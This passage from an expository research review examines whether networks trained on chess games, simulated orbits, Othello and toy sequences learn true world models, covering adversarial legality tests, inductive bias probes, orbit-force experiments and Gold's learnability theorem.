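| 16 million Lichess | All legal tokens | 99.98% | 91.4% | 95.1% |

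None of the 24 networks is sound, and 20 failed in more than 90 percent of games against this oracle. A network's legal-move rate is a poor guide to how often it fails. The network with the best rate, 99.98 percent, failed about twice as often as the ordinary Lichess network, whose rate was 99.85 percent. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with 24 networks of another transformer design, LLaMA, and found them even less sound.

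The network fails if it makes an illegal move or outputs the end-of-game token while the game is still in progress. The original oracle led the ordinary network trained on 10 million random games to make an illegal move in 44.5 percent of games and to declare a false ending in 50.2 percent. No game in that data set stops early, so these false endings are errors. But 70 percent of the Lichess games end before the rules require it, mostly by resignation or agreed draw, so a network trained on them may output the token because it predicts a resignation. The ordinary Lichess network failed in 28.7 percent of games when White played the network's own choices, but it made an illegal move in only 3.0 percent. Balogh and Jelasity found that illegal moves greatly outnumbered false endings in almost all other cases.

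A network that wins quickly also has fewer chances to break a rule. Against random play, the ordinary Lichess network's games lasted about 50 moves after the opening, presumably because it soon checkmated its opponent. The Lichess network trained on all legal tokens learned nothing about which moves are good, and its games lasted about 132 moves. Part of the apparent soundness of the ordinary Lichess and Stockfish networks may therefore be due to their skill at chess.

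### From errors per move to errors per game

The lowest legal-move rate among the networks trained on the large data sets was 99.75 percent. If errors were independent, the chance of playing a 75-move game without any would be

0.9975⁷⁵ ≈ 0.83

so about 17 percent of games would contain at least one illegal move. A typical game in these data sets has between 70 and 97 moves. A network that plays only Black makes about 37 of the 75 moves, which lowers the figure to about 9 percent.

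The oracle does much more damage because it chooses which positions the network faces. With about 30 legal moves per turn, it can examine about 37 × 30 = 1,110 positions in a game, and it needs only one in which the network's reply is illegal. If each position independently had a 0.25 percent chance of causing an error, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.9975¹¹¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

A network can therefore be as reliable as its test score suggests and still lose nearly every game to an opponent that searches for its errors.

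Real errors are not independent, because some kinds of positions cause far more of them than others. In ordinary play, this clustering makes a network look better, since the same number of errors falls into fewer games. Under attack, it can make the network fail more often, because an opponent can steer towards those positions. The calculation predicts that the ordinary Lichess network, with a legal-move rate of 99.85 percent, would fail in about 81 percent of 75-move games. It failed in only about 38.5 percent of games against the original oracle, perhaps because those games were too short, or too close to normal play, to reach many error-prone positions.

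### Unfamiliar openings and long games

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess network looked sound because its own good moves kept leading the game back to familiar positions. They therefore replaced the normal openings with random legal moves that did not occur in the training data. The ordinary Lichess network failed in the following shares of games:

| Opening | Random play | Detour attack | Board-state attack | Original oracle |
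|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from training games | 10.7% | about 7% | about 6% | about 38.5% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 16.5% | 8.0% | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 27.0% | 14.8% | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 37.4% | 24.5% | 86.4% |

Every attack became more successful as the opening grew longer. Weaker play by the network may explain part of the increase. Karvonen's larger network scored 69.6 percent against Stockfish's lowest level from the normal starting position, but only 16.7 percent after 20 random moves. A probe for the players' skill classified 99.4 percent of such games as played by weak players, and strengthening the network's encoding of high skill raised the score to 43.2 percent. The network seems to have played badly partly because it was predicting what bad players would do. A Lichess network that plays worse after a random opening may take longer to win,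 which gives the oracle more turns. But weak players on Lichess also make only legal moves, so imitating them cannot by itself explain an illegal move.

Random openings make the positions unfamiliar and also mean that more moves have already been played. Walker and Lyons (2026) separated these effects in *Chess-World-Model*. They trained a transformer and three recurrent designs, which update a fixed-size summary after each move, on up to 10 million Lichess games. The networks had to output the complete position after every move, including castling rights and move counters, and an answer counted only if all 75 items were right. The largest networks were correct 99.95 to 99.99 percent of the time on human games, 96.60 to 99.03 percent on random games cut to the same lengths, and 61 to about 80 percent on full-length random games.

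Unfamiliar positions alone raised the error rate from at most 0.05 percent to between 1 and 3.4 percent, and longer games raised it much further. Some of the errors in long games may involve only the move counters, which reach values rarely seen in human games. None of these networks learned to track the position exactly, even though they were trained to predict the true position.

Mészáros and colleagues gave their network the position itself, so it didn't have to track the pieces. It chose a legal move in all 1,000 ordinary test positions, in 97.2 percent of positions with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three queens, and in 90.2 percent of artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. No legal game can produce 15 knights, so the errors on those boards don't count against soundness. They do suggest that the network can misapply the rules even when it is given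 the position.

Balogh and Jelasity removed all games of more than 150 moves from the training data. Many of the networks, especially those trained on large data sets with all legal tokens as targets, played reliably up to about that length and then suddenly failed. These late failures account for much of these networks' 91 percent failure rate against random play.

They conclude that the networks don't use an abstract board that is independent of the length of the game. A simpler explanation is that GPT-2, which they used, learns a separate list of numbers for each position in the transcript and had no training examples for the later positions. A network that tracked the board perfectly up to move 150 could therefore fail afterwards. LLaMA encodes positions differently, and some of the LLaMA networks could still predict legal moves after move 150, though they also became less reliable there.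 Whatever the cause, the breakdown shows that the networks are not sound, because legal games can last longer than 150 moves.

### Whether the network uses the decoded board

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks, the board that a probe decodes plays no causal role in the choice of move. One reason is that the board-state attack made the probes much less accurate but caused relatively few failures. Against the ordinary network trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded 54.1 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 percent for random play. Training with board labels raised the probe's accuracy on this data set from 95.5 percent to nearly 100 percent, but the original oracle still won 97.6 percent of games, compared with 97.2 percent before.

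They also checked whether the illegal moves made during the board-state attack were legal on the board that the probe decoded from the network's activations. If a wrong board had caused these moves, they should have been legal on that board. For the ordinary Lichess network, only 19.3 percent of them were, and for the Lichess network with board labels, only 2.3 percent were.

Their last piece of evidence is a comparison of two gradients. One is the direction of change in the activations that would most increase the error in the predicted move, and the other is the direction that would most increase the probe's error. If both tasks relied on the same information, one might expect the directions to be similar. On average they were almost at right angles, with a cosine between 0 and 0.034, where 1 would mean the same direction.

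These results are weaker evidence than they seem, mainly because the probes read only the last layer. The network computes its token probabilities directly from that layer, so no later layer could use a board represented there to work out legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity's probes and attacks would have given the same results on a network that uses its board in the middle layers to choose a move and still carries an unused copy to the last layer.

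Karvonen's interventions support this explanation. He found a piece that the network was about to move, subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, and checked whether the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece. Without any edit, 41.0 percent of the smaller, eight-layer network's moves were legal on that board. Editing only the fifth layer raised the figure to 85.5 percent, while editing only the last raised it to 42.5 percent. Chawla and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a network trained on both Othello and a copy of the game with scrambled move tokens. Rotating the activations for one version made the network predict the right moves for the other, except when they applied the rotation at the last layer.

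The near-right angles are also expected by chance. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036 of zero, so a small cosine is weak evidence of independence. In Chawla and colleagues' network, the probe directions for the two versions of Othello had an average cosine of 0.03 when compared directly, no higher than for shuffled directions. But rotating one set to fit the other raised the average to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random sets, which shows that the two sets had almost the same internal structure.

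The finding about illegal moves on the decoded board is harder to dismiss, but the network may know where the pieces are and apply a rule wrongly, for example by moving a piece that must stay where it is to protect the king. This would explain most of the errors in these experiments at least as well as a wrong board would. The most common errors included attempts to move a piece that had no legal move, and violations such as jumping over a piece or moving a king next to the other king. Only attempts to move from an empty square or to move an opponent's piece are clear signs of a wrong board, and the oracle produced relatively more errors that involve the rules.

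When Karvonen edited several layers of the larger network to delete a piece from its internal board, the share of its moves that were legal on the changed board rose from 40.5 to 92.0 percent. Much of this gain requires only that the network stop moving the deleted piece and move another one instead. A move that is legal only after the deletion, such as a queen moving to the vacated square, would be better evidence that the network treats the square as empty. At least 6.6 percent of its moves were of this kind, because 92.0 percent were legal on the changed board and 85.4 percent on the original. The edits show that the network uses its board, but they are less convincing than the Othello edits, after which the Othello network had to find a new set of legal moves almost without error.

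Results on checkers confirm that probes can decode the board from a network that does not reliably play legally. Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024), in *CheckersGPT*, trained one network on human games and another on random ones. The network trained on random games rarely produced a legal sequence, yet probes decoded its board about as accurately as the other network's. However, their measure of legality was strict, because one wrong character made a whole sequence invalid.

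### Refuting soundness and confirming it

One illegal reply after a legal game shows that the model is unsound, and anyone who knows the rules can check it. Failing to find one doesn't prove the model sound, because a better search might succeed. The ordinary Lichess network failed in about 7 percent of games against the detour attack, 38.5 percent against the original oracle, 48.1 percent against the variant that adds up probabilities, and 86.4 percent against the original oracle after 60 random moves. A tester who had tried only the detour attack would have thought the network much closer to sound.

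Random sampling can put an upper bound on the error rate, but only for positions like those in the sample. Mészáros and colleagues' network made no illegal move in 1,000 ordinary positions, which rules out, with 95 percent confidence, an error rate above about 0.3 percent. The network could still make an error every few hundred positions, and the test does not measure how often it errs in positions that an opponent picks. A tester cannot check every game either, because 30 legal moves per position give about 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of 60 moves.

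Adversarial failures matter even when nobody is trying to make the network fail. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied programs that plan by searching for the actions that a learned world model predicts will come closest to achieving a goal. In a simulated task that required passing through a door in a wall, plans from a common planner succeeded 56 percent of the time after 11 rounds of search but only 39 percent after 30, even though the predicted outcome kept improving throughout. The longer the program searched, the more it favoured plans that looked good because of the model's errors.

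Even a highly skilled program can have such weaknesses. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites the Go program KataGo, which plays better than any human but loses to opponents trained specifically to make it blunder.

Balogh and Jelasity's oracle needs the rules of chess to list White's legal moves and to recognise illegal replies. Without the rules, a tester could still search for replies that look strange, but could not tell whether any were wrong.

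## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the law of gravity

An illegal chess move proves that a network has a rule wrong. Accurate predictions of a planet's path are harder to interpret, because different theories can give the same path. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the early seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from his law of gravity. A network that predicts positions correctly could be using Kepler's description, Newton's law, or neither.

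### Two theories of one orbit

Kepler's theory is geometric. A planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The square of the time per orbit is proportional to the cube of half the ellipse's length, a. One can predict a planet's position by fitting an ellipse to its past positions and moving the planet along the ellipse at the speed the area rule requires.

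Newton's theory starts from the force between the two bodies. If the planet has mass m₁, the sun has mass m₂ and the distance between them is r, then

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Dividing by m₁ gives the planet's acceleration towards the sun, Gm₂/r². To predict, one takes the current position and velocity, updates both over a short time using this acceleration, and repeats.

For one planet and a fixed sun, Newton's procedure traces exactly the ellipse that Kepler's assumes, so no record of positions can distinguish the two theories. But only Newton's theory can predict what would happen if the sun suddenly lost half its mass while a planet was on a circular orbit. The planet's speed v satisfies v² = Gm₂/r. The speed needed to escape from the lighter sun satisfies v² = 2G(m₂/2)/r, which is the same, so Newton's theory predicts that the planet would leave for good. Kepler's laws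 don't include mass, so they can't give this prediction or the force on a planet, which is vastly greater than the force on a pebble in the same orbit.

### Accurate positions and nonsensical forces

A year after the taxi study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained on orbits had learned Newton's law of gravity. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each system has a sun and one to ten planets, and its transcript lists the x and y coordinates of every body at intervals of a week or six months. Each axis spans 100 times the distance from the earth to the sun and is divided into 7,000 bins, each with its own token.

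The network's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.) When the network predicted one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. This pull makes real planets depart slightly from their ellipses, and Newton's theory explains these departures while Kepler's doesn't. A network therefore wouldn't have predicted the training data any better by learning Newton's theory instead of Kepler's.

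The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict forces, meaning they continued its training on a smaller set of examples with a new target. They first tested it on the eight planets of our solar system, supplying 1 percent of the true forces. The network predicted the remaining forces poorly.

In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on 1,000 others. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to five random samples of 1,000 predictions each. Newton's law would give m₁m₂/r² every time. The search returned these formulas:

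| Sample | Formula for the predicted force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. As a control, the researchers built an "oracle", a simple predictor that receives the true masses, positions and velocities and averages the two most similar examples. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

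Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples come from the predictions of one fine-tuned network on one set of test systems. It seems more likely that no short formula describes those predictions, and that the search fitted chance features of each sample. Either way, the network did not apply Newton's law.

The comparison with the oracle is also somewhat unfair, because the oracle received m₁ directly. A light planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so m₁ can't be inferred from positions alone. The researchers partly compensated by including two labelled moments from each test system in the fine-tuning data.

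Two other results suggest that the missing masses are not the whole explanation. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest force on each planet was 1, which cancels the masses, but the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths reveal the masses because both bodies move noticeably. The search still returned a wrong formula, m₁/exp(r).

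The researchers gave a similar task to three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt contained 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, but didn't identify those ten values as forces. The models' estimates for the other positions were mostly poor. But their training text must have included many descriptions of Newton's law, so a system that fails this kind of test may have learned the law and failed to apply it.

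### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues wanted a test that covered more than force, so they based one on *inductive bias*, the kind of rule a learner tends to adopt when several rules fit the data. Every learner needs such a tendency because a few examples never determine the rest. If a network has learned that a system's state determines what happens, it should tend to assume that a new quantity also depends on the state.

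The test is called an inductive bias probe, though unlike the probes in the Othello experiments, it doesn't read activations. It works as follows when the number of states is finite:

1. Postulate a world model, in the form of a function φ that gives the state φ(x) reached by each history x.
2. Assign each state a 0 or a 1 at random, and label 100 histories accordingly. Call this data set D.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on D to get a predictor m_D.
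4. Record what m_D predicts for other histories.
5. Repeat with new random labels, starting from the original network each time, until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.

Two scores summarise the predictions. The first, R-IB, measures whether the network respects the state, and the second, D-IB, whether it distinguishes states:

R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

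The probabilities are over random pairs of histories and random data sets. In an interview for MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa illustrated the simplest test system with a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog calls out each move, and a listener has to work out where it is.

Suppose there are only two pads, and the frog starts on pad 1. It calls R for a jump to the right, L for a jump to the left and S for staying put. The histories S and RL end on pad 1, and R and RLR end on pad 2. Let each data set label only RL and R, and compare three learners on all four histories:

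| How the learner extrapolates | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| By the pad on which the frog ends | 1 | 1/2 |
| By whether the history contains an L | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Always predicts 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second learner fits both labelled examples every time, so its training error is the same as the first learner's. But it gives S the label of R, although the two histories end on different pads, and it gives RLR the label of RL. The third learner respects the state perfectly because it ignores its input, like the uniform guesser in cumulative Connect-4. Even the first learner's D-IB is only 1/2, because two pads receive the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

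The two scores test for the same errors as the compression and distinction tests on taxi routes, which are splitting one state and merging two. Those tests use the network's existing predictions, while the scores use what it learns next. The scores also depend only on whether two states are equal, so they are the same whether the experimenter describes an Othello board as black and white or as "mine" and "yours", a choice that made the early linear probes' results misleading.

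Orbits need a different version of the test because positions and velocities vary continuously. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small data sets whose outputs were random linear functions of the Newtonian state (masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They then checked whether its predictions for two moments differed about as much as an oracle's did. The match was poor, and the network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

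### Lily pads and Othello

The researchers also tested five kinds of network on a row of five positions and on Othello. RNNs and LSTMs are older recurrent designs, and Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that also carry a summary forward from step to step. After ordinary next-token training, the top prediction of every network was legal all the time on the row and at least 99.2 percent of the time in Othello. Their rescaled scores on the probe were much less impressive:

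| Network | Row, R-IB | Row, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without next-token training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The scores were high when the row had only two positions but fell as the researchers added more. The transformer was consistently the weakest design on this task.

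The last row of the table is the most surprising because, by these scores, the transformer trained on 20 million Othello games had no stronger tendency to extrapolate according to the board than one with random parameters. But the same training helped a great deal on other new tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned both transformers to predict which colour had more discs on the board, the trained one was right 95.6 percent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 percent. When the task was to predict whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board, the figures were 96.5 and 85.5 percent. Next-token training had evidently taught the network something useful about the board that the probe did not detect.

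One reason may be that the Othello scores come from a narrow set of positions. In a random sample of games, two histories usually reach the same board only if they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well just by tracking which moves had been played. To prevent this, the researchers used 210 ten-move openings that are all reorderings of the same moves. The scores therefore cover only the first ten moves of closely related games.

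The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. As the number of labelled examples rose from 10 to 500, the transformer's D-IB in Othello rose from 0.36 to 0.85, while its R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58. The starting network was the same each time, so neither score depends only on what the network had learned before fine-tuning.

Still, the scores have some practical value, because networks that did better on the probe tended to do better on the new Othello tasks. The correlation between probe score and task accuracy ranged from 0.48 for identifying the colour with more discs overall to 0.96 for identifying the colour with more discs along the edge.

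### Merging boards with the same legal moves

If the networks don't extrapolate based on the true state, they may be using a coarser one. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group together states that allow the same next moves. On the row of five pads, the frog can make all three calls from pads 2, 3 and 4, so a listener who only has to predict a legal next call doesn't immediately need to distinguish those pads. In Othello, many different boards also allow the same moves.

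To test this, the researchers calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and for pairs with different legal moves. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 on the first kind of pair and 0.63 on the second, while Mamba scored 0.49 and 0.73. All five designs scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves, both in Othello and on the row. The researchers also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. Even when a predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the true board.

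A natural explanation is that next-token training directly rewards only what helps predict the next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examines how training shapes the encoding of Othello squares that don't affect the next legal moves. It traces the tendency to merge boards to this direct part of the training signal.

The merging is only partial, since a score of 0.46 is well above zero. Partial merging is also compatible with the linear probes reading 99.6 percent of squares correctly. A disc that doesn't affect the next move may matter ten moves later, so tracking it can improve the network's later predictions. The network may encode the disc but still give it little weight when learning a new task from 100 examples.

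### Fitting ellipses or computing forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argued in *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026) that the orbit network had failed partly because of how its training data represented space. Each bin's token starts as its own random list of 768 numbers, so nothing in the input indicates that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501 in space. The network has to learn this from the orbits.

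To test how well it had done so, the researchers looked for directions in the learned lists that gave each bin's x and y coordinates. The best directions had an R² of only about 0.86 for both. When the researchers used them to draw a circular orbit, it came out as four blurred clouds. They call this a deal-breaker, because a network can't compute a force that depends on distance if it can't compute distances.

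This argument is not conclusive alone. The network predicted positions almost perfectly, so later layers may have contained a better map than the token lists did, and as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the map could be nonlinear. But they also studied how such a map forms, using simple waves in one dimension. With V bins and D training tokens, the shortfall from a perfect map was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

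By this formula, halving the number of bins cuts the shortfall by a factor of about 2.5, and doubling the data cuts it by a factor of about 2.2. With 7,000 bins, the benefit of adding data shrank markedly as the data set grew. Using fewer bins helped much more than adding data, but it also makes the positions less precise.

Entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem, but it creates another. The network predicts a path by feeding each predicted position back in as input, and without bins to round them off, small errors grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target:

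loss = Σ ‖ r_{i+1} − f(r_i + σε_i, …, r_0 + σε_0) ‖²

Here r_i is the position at step i, f is the network, ε_i is random noise and σ sets its strength. With a moderate σ of 0.1, the predicted paths stayed close to the true ones. With the best settings for each method, continuous coordinates gave smaller errors than tokens at every data set size tested.

Their last change was to the context, the number of past positions that the network receives. Newton's law needs very few. If Δt is the time between observations and A(r_i) is the acceleration at position r_i, then for small Δt

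r_{i+1} ≈ 2r_i − r_{i−1} + A(r_i)Δt²

Two positions are therefore enough, whereas an ellipse is easier to fit to many. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for two groups of quantities in their activations. The Newtonian group was the size of the force and its x and y components. The Keplerian group was half the length and half the width of the ellipse, and the two components of a vector that points along its long axis. They report the best R² from any layer:

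| Positions in context | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Between these extremes, the balance shifted steadily from forces to ellipses as the context grew. Liu and colleagues conclude that a network computes forces when its context is short and fits ellipses when it is long.

The difference between the networks seems to be one of degree, since an R² of 0.9 means that each also encoded much of the other theory's quantities. The task was also simpler than the one in 2025, because every planet orbited the same sun. The force per unit of a planet's mass therefore depended only on the planet's position, and the network never had to infer a mass.

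The evidence for forces also comes only from linear probes, with no interventions to test whether the network uses the information they decode. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed that probes can be accurate even when a model's predictions are wrong. They took an exact simulator of a pole balanced on a cart and added errors only to its predictions of the next state. Probes still decoded the current state perfectly, but a controller that planned with these predictions did worse as the errors grew.

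Liu and colleagues also did not repeat the test that the earlier network had failed. They describe the 2025 result as a failure of the network's internal representations, but Vafa and colleagues tested the network's predictions after fine-tuning and did not search its activations for forces. A network that encodes forces almost perfectly might do well on the inductive bias probe, but the probing results alone don't establish that.

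### Judging a network by a law already known

Liu and colleagues could recognise the Newtonian network because they knew what to look for, and they list this as a limitation. Someone who chose between the networks by held-out error would have picked one that fitted ellipses instead. Those networks had longer contexts and made more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two.

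*From Kepler to Newton* says in its abstract that such biases need not "know that much about the underlying law". That is fair for smooth coordinates and noise in training, which would suit many physical systems. It is less convincing for a context of two positions, which the researchers chose because Newton's law determines the next position from the last two. Someone studying an unfamiliar system wouldn't know how many past observations to allow.

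Newer work also uses known laws as the standard. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a network trained on simulated positions and velocities, without physical labels, whose learned components oscillate at the frequencies of the orbits. These frequencies scaled with the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, where Kepler's law requires −1.5. The agreement is impressive, but researchers can recognise it as a success only because they already know Kepler's law. Newton's theory implies the same relation, so the result can't show whether the network is closer to Kepler's theory or Newton's.

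A failed fine-tuning test is also ambiguous, because the result depends on how training changes the network. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a small transformer on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The network was never given the cities' coordinates, but its activations came to contain a clear map of the world. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on questions about them.

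After fine-tuning on angles, the network could also answer the other kinds of question about the new cities, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could answer only distance questions about them. Across pairs of tasks, a probe fitted to the old cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much when the pair included distance. Another network, trained with the invented cities from the start, placed them as accurately as any others. The first network had a good map, but some kinds of training did not use it. The orbit network might likewise have encoded something closer to Newton's theory than its fine-tuned predictions suggest, though Park's result is not evidence that it did.

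The inductive bias probe also requires a proposed world model, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. A low score shows that the network doesn't extrapolate based on the proposed states, but it doesn't show what the network uses instead. The researchers had to guess a second candidate world model and test it to find the merging of boards.

Even a perfect score might not distinguish Kepler's theory from Newton's. If the sun's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, its place on that ellipse and its direction of travel, and vice versa. Two states that are the same under one theory are therefore the same under the other. The version of the probe for finite states depends only on which states are the same, so the same approach could not tell the theories apart. The version for orbits can favour Newton only because the researchers decided that new quantities should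 be linear functions of positions, velocities and masses. That decision is a judgement about which functions count as simple, and it can't be derived from the orbits.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, call the 2025 orbit experiment the starkest example of a gap between prediction and explanation. They write that models trained on orbits consistently fail to internalise Newton's mechanics, which is too strong given what Liu and colleagues found five months earlier. They also point out that methods for interpreting networks describe the model, not the world. Finding a force in a network's activations shows what the network computes, but only observations of planets can show whether that force acts on them. In this case, physicists had established long before that Newton's law holds to a close approximation, though Einstein's theory has replaced it.

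Vafa told MIT that the researchers hope to use problems with known answers as a test bed. A method that does well on them would deserve more trust on problems whose answers are unknown. This is reasonable, but the trust should apply to the whole procedure, including its settings. Transformers trained on the same kind of orbits leaned towards ellipses or forces depending on how many past positions they received, so success with one setting is weak evidence of success with another.

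A system that writes down its law is easier to check than one that only predicts, but the checker still needs something to compare the law with. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 16 rounds of experiments in a simulated world with unfamiliar physics. The model produced a law in which gravity weakens with distance as 1/r instead of 1/r², and a program to calculate the motion. The law omitted a constant northward acceleration. The evaluation detected the omission because the benchmark's designers had built that acceleration into the simulation.

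## A finite machine that can only be watched

An observer of an unfamiliar machine has no answer key like the one that a simulation's designers hold. Suppose a sealed machine prints strings of the letters a and b, and these are the first ten:

b, bb, aa, baa, aba, baba, abba, bbaba, bbaa, aabb

Each of the ten strings contains an even number of a's, counting zero as even. The machine may follow that rule, or it may be able to print any string, in which case the pattern is a coincidence. Both possibilities are finite automata. The unrestricted machine needs one state, and the even machine needs two, to track whether the number of a's so far is even or odd. The strings come from a 1967 paper by Jerome Feldman, and Horning used them to compare these two explanations in *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (1969).

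The observer can wait for more strings but can't enter one to see whether the machine accepts it. A single string with an odd number of a's would refute the even rule, but no string can refute the unrestricted rule, because it allows every string.

### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem, which Balogh and Jelasity cite as a reason for leaving completeness aside, is about observers in this position. It relies on three definitions:

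- A *language* is a set of strings, such as all the strings that a machine can print.
- A *text* for a language is an endless list that contains every string of the language at least once and no other strings. The order is arbitrary, and strings may repeat.
- A learner names a language after each item on the list. It *identifies* a language *in the limit* if, on every text for that language, it eventually names the right language and never changes its guess again.

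The theorem is that if a class contains every finite language and at least one infinite language, no learner can identify every language in the class from text.

Clark and Lappin (2010), in *Computational Learning Theory and Language Acquisition*, give a short proof. Take any learner, and let s₁, s₂, s₃, … be the strings of the infinite language. The following list defeats the learner:

1. Repeat s₁ until the learner guesses {s₁}.
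2. Repeat s₂ until it guesses {s₁, s₂}.
3. Repeat s₃ until it guesses {s₁, s₂, s₃}, and continue in the same way.

If the learner fails to make one of these guesses, the list repeats the same string forever and is a text for a finite language that the learner has failed to identify. If the learner makes every guess, the list eventually contains every string of the infinite language, but the learner keeps returning to finite languages and never settles on the infinite one.

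A finite automaton can store any finite list of strings, and some automata, such as the even machine, allow infinitely many. Gold's theorem therefore applies to the class of all finite automata. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, stresses that the theorem covers every learner, whatever its memory or biases, so a preference for simple rules doesn't help. But it applies only to classes of languages, not to a single language, since a learner that always guesses the rules of chess identifies chess without seeing any games.

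In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out which classes of languages a learner can identify. Each language L in the class must contain a finite set of strings that no smaller language in the class contains in full. A smaller language is one that allows only some of the strings in L. Once that set has appeared, the learner can guess L without allowing too many strings. In Gold's class, the infinite language has no such set, because any finite sample from it is itself a language in the class.

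Game transcripts are the same kind of data. They record the moves that players made, all of them legal, but don't show which other moves would have been illegal. Balogh and Jelasity point out that next-token training on good games therefore doesn't let a network distinguish illegal moves from bad ones.

The theorem does not rule out learning Othello, because a game has at most 60 moves and so the set of legal games is finite. Gold showed that a learner can identify any finite language by always guessing that it consists of exactly the strings seen so far. In Othello, this learner would be right only after it had seen every legal game, so it is useless in practice.

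A known limit on the number of states also avoids the theorem, because it leaves only finitely many automata. The learner can order their languages so that each comes before any larger language that contains it, and always guess the first one that fits the data. With only the even and unrestricted machines as candidates, it would guess "even" until a string with an odd number of a's appeared. This learner eventually settles on the right language, but it cannot confirm that it has. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) uses a similar pair of languages to show that no fixed number of strings is enough, since the first odd string can come arbitrarily late in a text for the unrestricted machine.

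### When illegal examples carry labels

Gold also considered data in which every possible string eventually appears with a label, legal or illegal. A learner can then list all finite automata in any order and always guess the first one that agrees with every label so far. Each wrong automaton ahead of the right one mislabels some string and is ruled out by the time that string appears. If the right automaton is number 5,000 on the list, the learner makes at most 4,999 wrong guesses before settling on it.

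The learner's final guess is correct, but the learner isn't given the number 5,000, so it can't determine which guess is final. A guess that has matched a million labelled strings may still be wrong about the next one.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 12 chess networks on all legal tokens, which is close to giving them such labels, but none of the networks was sound. Gold's learner receives endless data and abandons a hypothesis as soon as one label contradicts it. A network that reduces its average error on a finite set of games has neither advantage.

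### When absence becomes evidence

The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that children might treat the absence of an expected sentence as a sign that it is ungrammatical. Johnson replies that Gold's theorem also covers learners who reason from absence. A text can omit any string for any length of time, so every such learner will be wrong on some text.

A machine that generates its strings at random can't leave strings out in this way. If the machine in the example were unrestricted and generated each letter by a fair coin toss, half of its strings would contain an odd number of a's. The probability of ten strings in a row with an even number of a's would then be 1/1,024.

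Horning turned this kind of reasoning into a general procedure. Each candidate is a grammar that assigns a probability to every string, and each has a prior probability, which is higher for simpler grammars. After a sample S, the learner chooses the grammar G with the largest value of

P(G) × P(S | G)

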